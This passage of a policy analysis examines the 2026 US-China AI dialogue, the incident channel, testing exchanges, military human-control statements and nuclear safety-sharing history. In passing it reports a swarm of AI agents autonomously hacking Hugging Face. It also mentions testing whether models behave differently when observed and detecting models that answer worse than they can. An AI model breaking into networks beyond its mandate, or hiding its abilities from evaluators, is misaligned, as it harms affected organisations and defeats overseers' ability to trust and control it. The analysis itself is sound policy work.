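After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published almost identical texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's cabinet, the State Council, announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

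"Super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, still uses "AI". If the American term covers all AI, the two texts have the same scope. But most people understand superintelligence as something far more capable than a human, and few would apply the word to software that distinguishes a frigate from a fishing boat. An official who did not want to report a fault in that software could argue that the channel was never meant to cover it. The governments would need to settle what the term covers at level two, vocabulary, before the channel could work reliably.

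The Chinese side also stated aims missing from the American announcement of the dialogue and channel. Its readout of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, commits the two countries to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and affirms that AI must stay under human control. Foreign minister Wang Yi repeated the point about misuse in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In October he went further, telling two American visitors that the countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump does not seem to want such rules. At the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation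 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Beijing appears to see the dialogue as a possible route to common rules, while Washington sees it as a way to avoid accidents and misunderstandings.

The details of the channel were probably still open after the summit. On 3 October, a week after both governments announced the channel, the headline of Brown (2026) was still *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

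### The exchange of testing practices

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the alert channel more firmly, as something the two sides had agreed to.

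Chinese sources do not confirm the testing exchange. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report on the speech, mentions the dialogue and its purpose of guarding against shared risks, but not testing. The omission does not mean that the Chinese government has refused the exchange, but it does mean that the exchange rests on one side's expectations.

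If it happens, the exchange would reach level three, which covers test methods. American specialists might explain how they check whether a model will help someone break into a power company's network, or whether it behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. They would not have to share any particular model's results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

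The exchange Bessent described probably would not cover military AI. Companies release models to customers, but a navy usually puts a system into service without telling outsiders. The exchange would not require either navy to explain how it tests its systems, such as a patrol boat in fog. Armed forces do use commercial models, though, so better testing of those models would also make some military systems safer.

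The companies that build the models also hold much of the knowledge about testing them, but neither government has said what part they would play. Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the plans. The export rules would still apply to any unpublished method an American company wanted to share, because an announcement that the two governments expect to exchange practices is not a licence.

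### Shenzhen and the statement on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new US rule on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips took effect. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his two descriptions of it. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

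Under the broader version, in which a human must take part in any military decision, an armed patrol boat may not open fire by itself. Under the narrower version, which covers only the launch of a major operation, the boat may fire at whatever its software selects, as long as a person ordered the operation. The narrower version is more plausible. Many warships carry guns that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically because a human would be too slow, and neither president is likely to have meant to give these up.

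"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the 2024 nuclear statement uses. It covers both an officer who approves each shot and one who switches the system on in the morning and then leaves.

The official Chinese account does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He could have meant weapons as well as chatbots, so Bessent's account may be accurate. But in 2024 each government published the nuclear commitment itself, so a Chinese officer could read in Chinese what his government had promised, whereas for the Shenzhen agreement he would have to rely on an American official's television interview.

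### Did the November exchange take place?

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a meeting of the AI dialogue. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they had not set a separate date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials could count the presidents' conversation about AI as the November exchange, though neither side seems to have described it that way. A quiet meeting is also possible, but one would expect a public notice, since the Chinese Commerce Ministry publicised the first meeting of another new body, the Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

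### What each commitment requires

The table shows the level of disclosure each commitment calls for, using the six levels from policy (1) to designs or model weights (6).

| Commitment | Level | Who runs it | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | 1 | No standing body | How far AI may shape the decision |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | 1–2, and 3 if it includes testing | The Treasury has led for the United States, and Vice-Premier He for China | Agenda, participants, whether it covers military AI |
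| Incident channel (September 2026) | 1 for a bare alert, up to 5 for an explanation | Not announced | Threshold, staffing, what follows an alert |
| Exchange of testing practices (Bessent, November 2026) | 3 | Presumably the dialogue | Whether China agrees, which models, the role of companies |
| Humans in major military decisions (Bessent, November 2026) | 1 | No standing body | "Major", "involved", and whether China accepts the wording |
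| Faster work on military crisis communications (September 2026) | 1 | Presumably the defence ministries | Whether it covers AI |

Neither government has announced a way to check any of these. This may not matter much for the channel, since a country that receives no warning of an incident and later learns of it from the news will know that the other side did not report it. The Shenzhen commitment is harder to check because that would require the same intrusive software inspection as any other promise of human approval.

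#### Which incidents would count?

The published agreement refers only to "incidents", but Bessent has described them more narrowly. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. By November he was describing the channel as one for serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of his prepared text.

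In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The November description would have required Washington to tell Beijing, because the models were American and the incident was serious. Under the September description, that requirement would have depended on whether the hack threatened national security, and on whose security it threatened. Washington could have kept its first alert at level one by saying only that an American company's agents had broken into a network and that the government had not ordered it. Chinese officials would then probably have asked how the agents got in and whether someone could make a Chinese model do the same. Those are level-five questions about weaknesses, and the agreement does not specify whether Washington would have to answer them.

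A criminal could use a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack an American hospital. It is unclear whether that model would count as one of China's "own" in Bessent's sense, because the developer no longer controls the copy. The Chinese government might not know about the attack until the US government told it.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the two sides need to recognise that both countries are vulnerable, but don't need to trust each other, for the channel to work. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.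 Even a well-designed channel can fail if nobody answers. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

#### The part of the defence ministries

The two defence ministries have no announced role in the AI dialogue or the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that at the September summit the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would let their armed forces talk in an emergency. The article does not link this work to AI.

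If a software fault made an American patrol boat act aggressively toward a Chinese frigate, the incident would fall under both the military line and the AI channel. Officers would naturally use the military line, but the people answering might understand ships and not the software. The AI channel might have the right specialists, but the US Treasury, which does not operate military vessels, has led the American side so far. The governments could solve this by agreeing which line to use for military systems and by connecting the two.

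Putting the Treasury in charge has one legal advantage, because Section 1201's limits on contact with the Chinese military do not bind Treasury officials. They could discuss policy, vocabulary and published test methods with Chinese civilians without the defence secretary's approval. They would still need the Pentagon's approval to discuss classified results or weaknesses of a military system.

### Russia

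The United States does not appear to have a comparable AI dialogue or incident channel with Russia. The two countries have older arrangements on incidents at sea and missile launches, but these cover an uncrewed ship or an AI-guided missile only to the extent that it behaves like any other ship or missile. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held a summit later that year. According to a Straits Times headline, it ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons and world peace.

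## Does sharing safety and testing methods make a rival stronger?

Sharing can make a rival stronger, because software that passes better tests works better in both war and peacetime. How much stronger depends on what each side shares. Published general methods add very little, while tests written for a particular weapon could add a great deal. Most of the dispute is about material between these two extremes. American and Chinese specialists would probably discuss such material if the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November 2026 goes ahead.

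### The case for withholding

A navy that does not trust its ship-recognition software will keep its uncrewed boats close to port or assign a sailor to watch each one. Suppose American engineers show Chinese engineers how to find out why such software fails in fog. The Chinese navy fixes the fault, sends its boats out in all weather and lets one sailor supervise ten of them. Although the Americans shared only a testing method, in a war their fleet would face more boats that identify targets more accurately.

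Tests also reveal information about their designers. If an American test set contains hundreds of scenes with fog and none with unusual deck lights, a Chinese analyst can guess that fog worries the Americans and that they may never have considered the lights. He can also learn from the scoring how small an error they can measure. Test results would help him even more, because he could use a table of error rates by weather to choose when to attack.

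Civilian safety research can have the same problem. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives three examples. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave well, but the same method can train it to promote Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model can break into computer networks can help train a model to do it. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese companies because the export controls have left them short of chips.

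Anthropic faced a similar choice in April 2026, when its Mythos model found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which defenders can patch and attackers can exploit. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the company's programme to help organisations protect themselves grew to 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

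RAND objects more broadly that "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". A military that trusts its AI more will use it for more important tasks. If the software is only slightly safer, it may then cause the crisis that sharing was supposed to prevent. American officials similarly feared that giving Pakistan permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, might lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

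RAND concedes that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This argument is more convincing for a technique that makes models much better at hacking than for a way of testing boats in fog. A few months' lead in fog testing would matter little unless a war started in those months.

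RAND is open to talks with China but prefers topics such as risk-management procedures, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, because discussing these reveals less than technical cooperation would.

### The case for sharing

The United States has an interest in how well China tests its weapons. A fault in a Chinese boat can kill American sailors even if China intended no attack. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and may retaliate.

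That interest covers only some of what testing improves. The United States benefits if testing keeps a Chinese torpedo from launching by accident, but is worse off if it makes the torpedo more accurate. Engineers can improve a torpedo's launch lock without changing its guidance. The same is largely true of a rule that stops an armed boat from firing when it loses its radio link. Safety and capability are harder to separate in recognition software, because the same model identifies both the fishing boat to avoid and the frigate to attack. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) favours cooperation with China but rejects the simple policy of competing on all capabilities and sharing all safety work, because the two are "deeply intertwined".

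Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks officials can still weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He argues that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The figures are illustrative, and there is no common scale for comparing safety with capability. The balance also depends on the system. A technique that barely improves a chatbot could make commanders willing to use a weapon they had left in storage because they did not trust it.

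Much of what the two sides might discuss is already public. CNAS (2024), the think tank that published Horowitz and Scharre's report, has released model practices for testing military AI, such as testing a system throughout its life and monitoring it after it enters service. American and Chinese scientists also write AI research papers together more often than scientists from any other two countries. This openness weakens the case for secrecy, but also the case for an exchange, because telling Chinese engineers about a method they can already read about doesn't improve safety. An exchange would be useful mainly for sharing what papers leave out, such as which tests turned out to be misleading, but this would also reveal information the other side doesn't already have.

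The United States could learn from China too. Sheehan points to China's mandatory registration and testing of AI models, and RAND points to incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations required by early 2025. Chinese models can also help directly. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident, according to Xiao.

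Secrecy may also make a rival less careful. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, which offered a way to catch up. Players in an experiment differ greatly from governments, and the result only partly supports sharing. The players were reckless because they were behind, and a test method that adds no capability would not help anyone catch up. Sharing the method might still help if it showed the trailing side that its rival was not cutting corners.

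#### What the supporters of sharing would leave out

Almost none of these writers proposes giving China the tests for an American weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the first talks to a short list of dangers from advanced models, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and errors that damage critical infrastructure. Specialists would compare testing protocols and ways to reduce each danger, and neither side would demand anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander, like Sheehan, would keep chip controls out of the talks. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter chip controls and still supports cooperation on safety.

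Chinese scholars are cautious about military systems too. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun Chenghao advises the two governments to build on principles they already share, such as human control of nuclear weapons, "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) proposes that each side list the subjects that are too sensitive, stop adding to the list, and exchange safety principles and best practices on the rest.

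RAND could accept much of this. The main disagreement is over technical methods for testing civilian models, which RAND would mostly avoid sharing. Sheehan would share them selectively, and would discuss testing in broader terms if the details proved too risky.

### Which areas of safety research are easiest to share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of safety research:

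- verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developers used to train it;
- protocols, meaning written procedures, including definitions of an incident and rules for reporting one;
- infrastructure, meaning shared software and computers for safety research;
- evaluations, meaning methods for measuring what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

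For each area they asked whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They gave these ratings:

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
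| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They concluded that verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals, though they did not rule out the other two areas. Bessent's exchange of methods for testing models before release would fall under evaluations, one of the two riskier areas.

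Sharing evaluation methods can make a rival's models more capable, because testers look for ways to get the best performance from a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. The instruction is useful in tests, but some developers have also built it into their products. Sharing a new technique like this with a rival would quickly improve the rival's models. A numerical score for a dangerous ability can also give someone who wants to build that ability a target. Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating on less sensitive problems, such as measuring false or biased answers, or finding out whether a model scored well only because its training data contained the test questions. Solving the second problem would also help armed forces that buy commercial models.

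By low-risk verification work, Bucknall and colleagues mean research into checking methods, so their view need not conflict with Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections expose military secrets. Two countries can design a device that measures a data centre's computing power without letting an inspector into a real one. Using the device is riskier, since an inspector may notice the building's security systems. A partner could also design in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues would reduce that risk by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

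Bucknall and colleagues' ratings are judgements based on examples, and they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. They also rated AI safety research in general. Tests for a military drone would very likely get a worse rating for the risk of exposing secrets, because they would have to describe the conditions in which the drone fights.

### Could safer systems cause more accidents?

RAND's seatbelt objection depends partly on numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the Chinese navy has 100 uncrewed boats, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident in any year, so it should expect 2 serious accidents a year. American engineers then share a test method that halves the chance to 1%. The navy trusts the boats more and increases the fleet to 250. It should now expect 2.5 serious accidents a year, even though each boat is safer.

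To find the break-even point, let $N$ be the number of boats, $p$ the yearly accident rate, $r$ the fraction by which the shared method cuts that rate, and $g$ the factor by which the fleet grows. Expected accidents go from $Np$ to $gN(1-r)p$, so they fall only if

$$g < \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

If the method halves the accident rate, $r$ is 0.5 and the fleet can double to 200 boats before the benefit disappears. If it cuts the rate by 90%, the fleet can grow to 1,000. The seatbelt objection is therefore strongest against methods that make systems only slightly safer but much more trusted.

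This calculation treats all 150 extra boats as a result of the sharing, but navies also build boats because they are inexpensive or because a rival is building them. The correct comparison is between the fleet China would have with the method and the fleet it would have without it. If China would have had 250 boats either way, it should expect 5 accidents a year without the shared method and 2.5 with it. If it has 250 boats after sharing, the break-even point is 125 boats without sharing, since 2% of 125 is also 2.5. Sharing reduces accidents if China would otherwise have had more than 125.

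Counting boats may still understate the danger. If the navy also sends each boat to sea for twice as many hours, and accidents rise in proportion, the break-even fleet falls from 200 to 100, and any growth in the fleet means more accidents than before. A navy that trusts its boats is also more likely to send them near an American destroyer during a crisis, where an accident would be far more serious than in a Chinese harbour.

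Sharing a method does less harm and less good if the rival would soon have found it anyway, because sharing only brings its effects forward. Suppose Chinese engineers would have found the same method six months later. In the original example, the navy should expect 1 accident in those six months without the method, or 1.25 if it gets the method and all 150 extra boats at once, so sharing adds a quarter of an accident.

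To replace the invented numbers, analysts would need data on accidents and near misses per hour at sea, and their severity, before and after a navy adopted a new test. They would also need to know why the navy bought more boats. Procurement records could show whether commanders delayed a purchase because the software failed its tests, then approved it once the software passed. Armed forces hold most of this information and have good reasons to keep it secret. Neither RAND nor the supporters of sharing provide such figures, so the size of the seatbelt effect for military AI is unknown.

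Even if accidents fell, American planners might still object to the method because it would leave them facing 250 reliable boats in a war. They would have to weigh the risk of an accidental war against the risk of losing one started deliberately.

### The risk at each level of disclosure

Policy statements (level one) do little to improve a rival's technology but can help it tactically. If the United States announces that its patrol boats never fire first, a Chinese crew can block one or try to tow it away with less fear of being shot. That drawback is usually small compared with the benefit of a frigate captain knowing what an approaching boat is likely to do.

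Sharing vocabulary, level two, carries almost no risk of making a rival stronger. An American can explain what he means by "autonomous" without describing any American system, as long as he chooses his examples carefully. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* came out of unofficial talks that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019, with 14 meetings by June 2026. American and Chinese experts each wrote their own definitions.

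Test methods, at level three, vary in risk more than anything else on the scale. Published advice to test boats in fog carries almost no risk. A new way of getting the best performance out of a model carries moderate risk, because a rival can immediately use it on its own models. The complete test set for an American weapon is more dangerous to share, because it shows where the navy expects to fight and what the navy has overlooked. Personal help usually gives away more than a document does, because an experienced engineer can spot in an hour why someone else's test is misleading. The ITAR's distinction between handing over a published method and helping a foreign military use it therefore makes technical sense, although the boundary is hard to identify in practice.

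At level four, the danger depends on how detailed the shared results are. A Chinese captain who saw an overall error rate of 4% would learn only that mistakes happen, which he already assumed. The same results broken down by weather, distance and type of ship would help him avoid being recognised, though they would do little to improve his own boats.

Sharing a weakness, at level five, with someone who might attack the system is normally a mistake. It may make sense if the US Navy has already fixed the fault in every boat, or if both countries built their software on the same open model and a certain pattern of lights fools both. In the second case, a warning might prevent a Chinese boat from attacking an American ship, but the Chinese could use the pattern against American boats until the US Navy had fixed them, so it would matter a great deal which side made its repairs first.

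For a military system, level six has the highest risk and hardly any safety benefit that a narrower disclosure could not provide. This does not apply to civilian models whose developers have already published the weights.

### What does silence protect if China can copy the models?

Chinese companies can learn from American AI models by using them, even if American officials refuse to discuss AI with China. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens (pieces of text) from models such as Claude and GPT over millions of exchanges. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers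 and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Anthropic had earlier reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges involving three of the six companies, according to Just Security.

China rejected the accusation, but Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that its foreign ministry did not answer any of the specific allegations. The advisory makes at least one mistake, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025, and these came out in August and September of that year.

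Copying a model by distillation can transfer particular skills, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and developers still need computing power. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms and data also contributed.

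Secrecy still does a lot to protect military systems. The Chinese navy cannot query the software on an American patrol boat millions of times, and a commercial chatbot's answers would not reveal how often that software fails in fog or which lights cause it to make errors. Rivals' ability to copy commercial models through distillation is therefore a poor argument for disclosing military test results or weaknesses.

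Withholding information protects commercial models much less, because the companies sell access to the abilities that Chinese developers want to copy. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plans will worry China's AI laboratories. Refusing to discuss how to test these models would not stop the copying, though sharing some testing methods could make it easier. According to the agencies, Chinese companies already try to detect countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect. A better method for recognizing when a model gives worse answers than it can would help them do this.

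Copying may also transfer abilities without the safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent agencies a memo about distillation. He warned that distilled models can lose the protections built into the originals, according to RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked To China*. If Chinese developers lack safeguards because they don't know how to build or test them, withholding safety methods leaves capable models more dangerous than they need to be, but if they know how and have chosen not to, American advice will change little. Specialists might learn which is true by talking to the developers.

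One of the advisory's recommendations could interfere with safety testing. The agencies want American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied answers are less useful. Shoker and colleagues hoped that rivals could check the safety of each other's models by questioning them from the outside. But Chinese researchers who question an American model for this purpose may look much like people trying to copy it, since both ask large numbers of difficult questions. The company would have to promise the researchers unaltered answers, and they could not easily tell whether it had kept that promise.

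## What happened when the United States shared or withheld nuclear safety technology?

Decades before military AI existed, American officials had to decide whether to help make a rival's nuclear weapons safer. They told the Soviet Union about a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, but refused to help China and Pakistan with the same technology. After the Cold War, the United States paid to secure Russia's warheads and helped develop a machine that checks a warhead's plutonium without revealing the warhead's design.

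### The lock and the Soviet Union

A nuclear weapon needs electrical signals to arm it and set off its explosives. A permissive action link (PAL) blocks those signals until someone enters a code. The crew can load, move and service a locked weapon but cannot arm it. If the president orders its use, headquarters releases the code, the crew enter it, and a switch inside the weapon closes. Other safety devices, such as a sensor that detects the acceleration of a launch, must still operate before the weapon can explode.

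Later PALs have longer codes than early ones and lock up after a limited number of wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, for example, a thief guessing at random has one chance in 100,000. Designers also put the later locks deep inside the weapon so a thief cannot easily wire around them.

A PAL does little to prevent accidents. If a lorry carrying a warhead catches fire, the explosives around the plutonium could go off and start a nuclear explosion. Designers call a warhead "one-point safe" if setting off its explosives at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. An engineer can describe a lock in general terms without revealing much about the weapon. One-point safety depends on the warhead's design, so the engineer cannot fully explain it without revealing more.

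In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, and officials feared that someone might seize one or fire it without orders. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, drew up an urgent programme to fit the weapons with permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorised use. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) outlines the programme.

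The administration then let Moscow learn about the locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. American scientists also seem to have raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. Soviet leaders could take some reassurance that a rogue American officer was less likely to start a war, and they might want locks of their own. The United States kept secret the circuits, the codes and the way the lock connected to the warhead. The public disclosure therefore gave Soviet engineers the idea of a lock but not a design, although RAND describes the episode as sharing the technology.

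The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to many of its weapons. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied the Soviet command system, thought its safeguards against unauthorised launch were in some respects stricter than the American ones. It is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed. Soviet leaders did not fully trust their officers and had at first put the KGB in charge of guarding warheads, so they might well have wanted locks anyway. But the disclosure did the United States very little harm, because knowing that a lock exists does not help anyone build a better missile.

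### China's request and the laboratory exchanges

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and he passed the request to Washington. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, according to Hecker.

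The secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act were a better reason for refusing to share the details of nuclear weapon locks with China than the Non-Proliferation Treaty was. The treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help other states acquire them. China had tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear power under the treaty, and a lock would not have given it a weapon it did not already have.

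By 1994, scientists at Los Alamos had concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling. The warheads did not appear to be one-point safe or to use explosives that resist fire and impact. The scientists thought Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links (PALs), which are locks meant to prevent unauthorized use.

That October Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. Their hosts proposed cooperation on eight subjects, including lasers, computational physics and the safeguarding of nuclear materials, and were particularly interested in weapons safety. That same week, without the visitors' knowledge, the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whom Hecker cites, found that the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation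 of warheads, which later allowed China to put several warheads on one missile. An American who advised the academy on safety would therefore have been helping an organisation that was also making its weapons more powerful.

The State Department limited the exchange with China to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it, and most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible links to the Pakistani and North Korean weapons programmes. The scientists could still discuss how to guard and measure plutonium and uranium and track every container. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine these methods into one system.

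#### The Cox Report

In 1998 a House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating American satellite companies' dealings with Chinese rocket makers, then extended its inquiry to the American weapons laboratories. Its report, completed in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Much of the suspicion came from a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

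A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might help with safety, command and control, and nonproliferation.

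The informant appeared two years before the exchange's joint projects began in 1997, so what he brought cannot have come from those projects. Earlier contacts remain a possible source, since Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978. According to Hecker, nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at the laboratory, but he was its director for much of that time and is not a neutral witness.

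The exchange between the weapons laboratories ended anyway. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut its ties with the Energy Department's laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004, a Chinese general wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. No export rule prevented Washington from sending one, but Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". The Cox Report had led some Chinese, including relatives of the weapons scientists, to believe that the scientists had stolen their achievements, and the general insisted on both statements.

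American and Chinese civilian institutes later resumed work on nuclear security. They improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a joint training centre opened near Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes the improvements also reached China's weapons sites through the civilian institutes, but he admits the Americans do not know to what extent. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that competition between the two governments has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, though experts still meet unofficially.

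Ending the exchange did not isolate China's weapons scientists. They had worked with Russian weapons institutes since 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, mostly on weapons-relevant science. The United States lost one of its few ways to observe the Chinese programme directly. But Hecker also says that his Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories organised their research, and that China later built a similar system. A sceptic could reasonably count that as a lasting gain for a rival.

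### Pakistan after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in November 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. The administration also considered offering permissive action links (PALs) but decided that the law did not allow it.

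The treaty was a stronger objection to sharing PALs with Pakistan than with China. Pakistan never joined it and first tested a weapon in 1998, so under the treaty it is not a nuclear power, and the United States may not help it acquire nuclear weapons. Even if a lock alone does not help a country acquire a bomb it already has, American engineers could hardly fit a modern PAL, which sits deep inside the warhead, without discussing the warhead's design.

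Pakistan might have refused American locks even if American law had allowed the United States to share them, because Pakistani officials suspected that the locks could contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. They also kept American officials away from sensitive sites, which made it hard to learn how Pakistan used the aid. Pakistan says it has developed its own coded locks, but outsiders cannot check how well they work.

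### Why some transfers succeed

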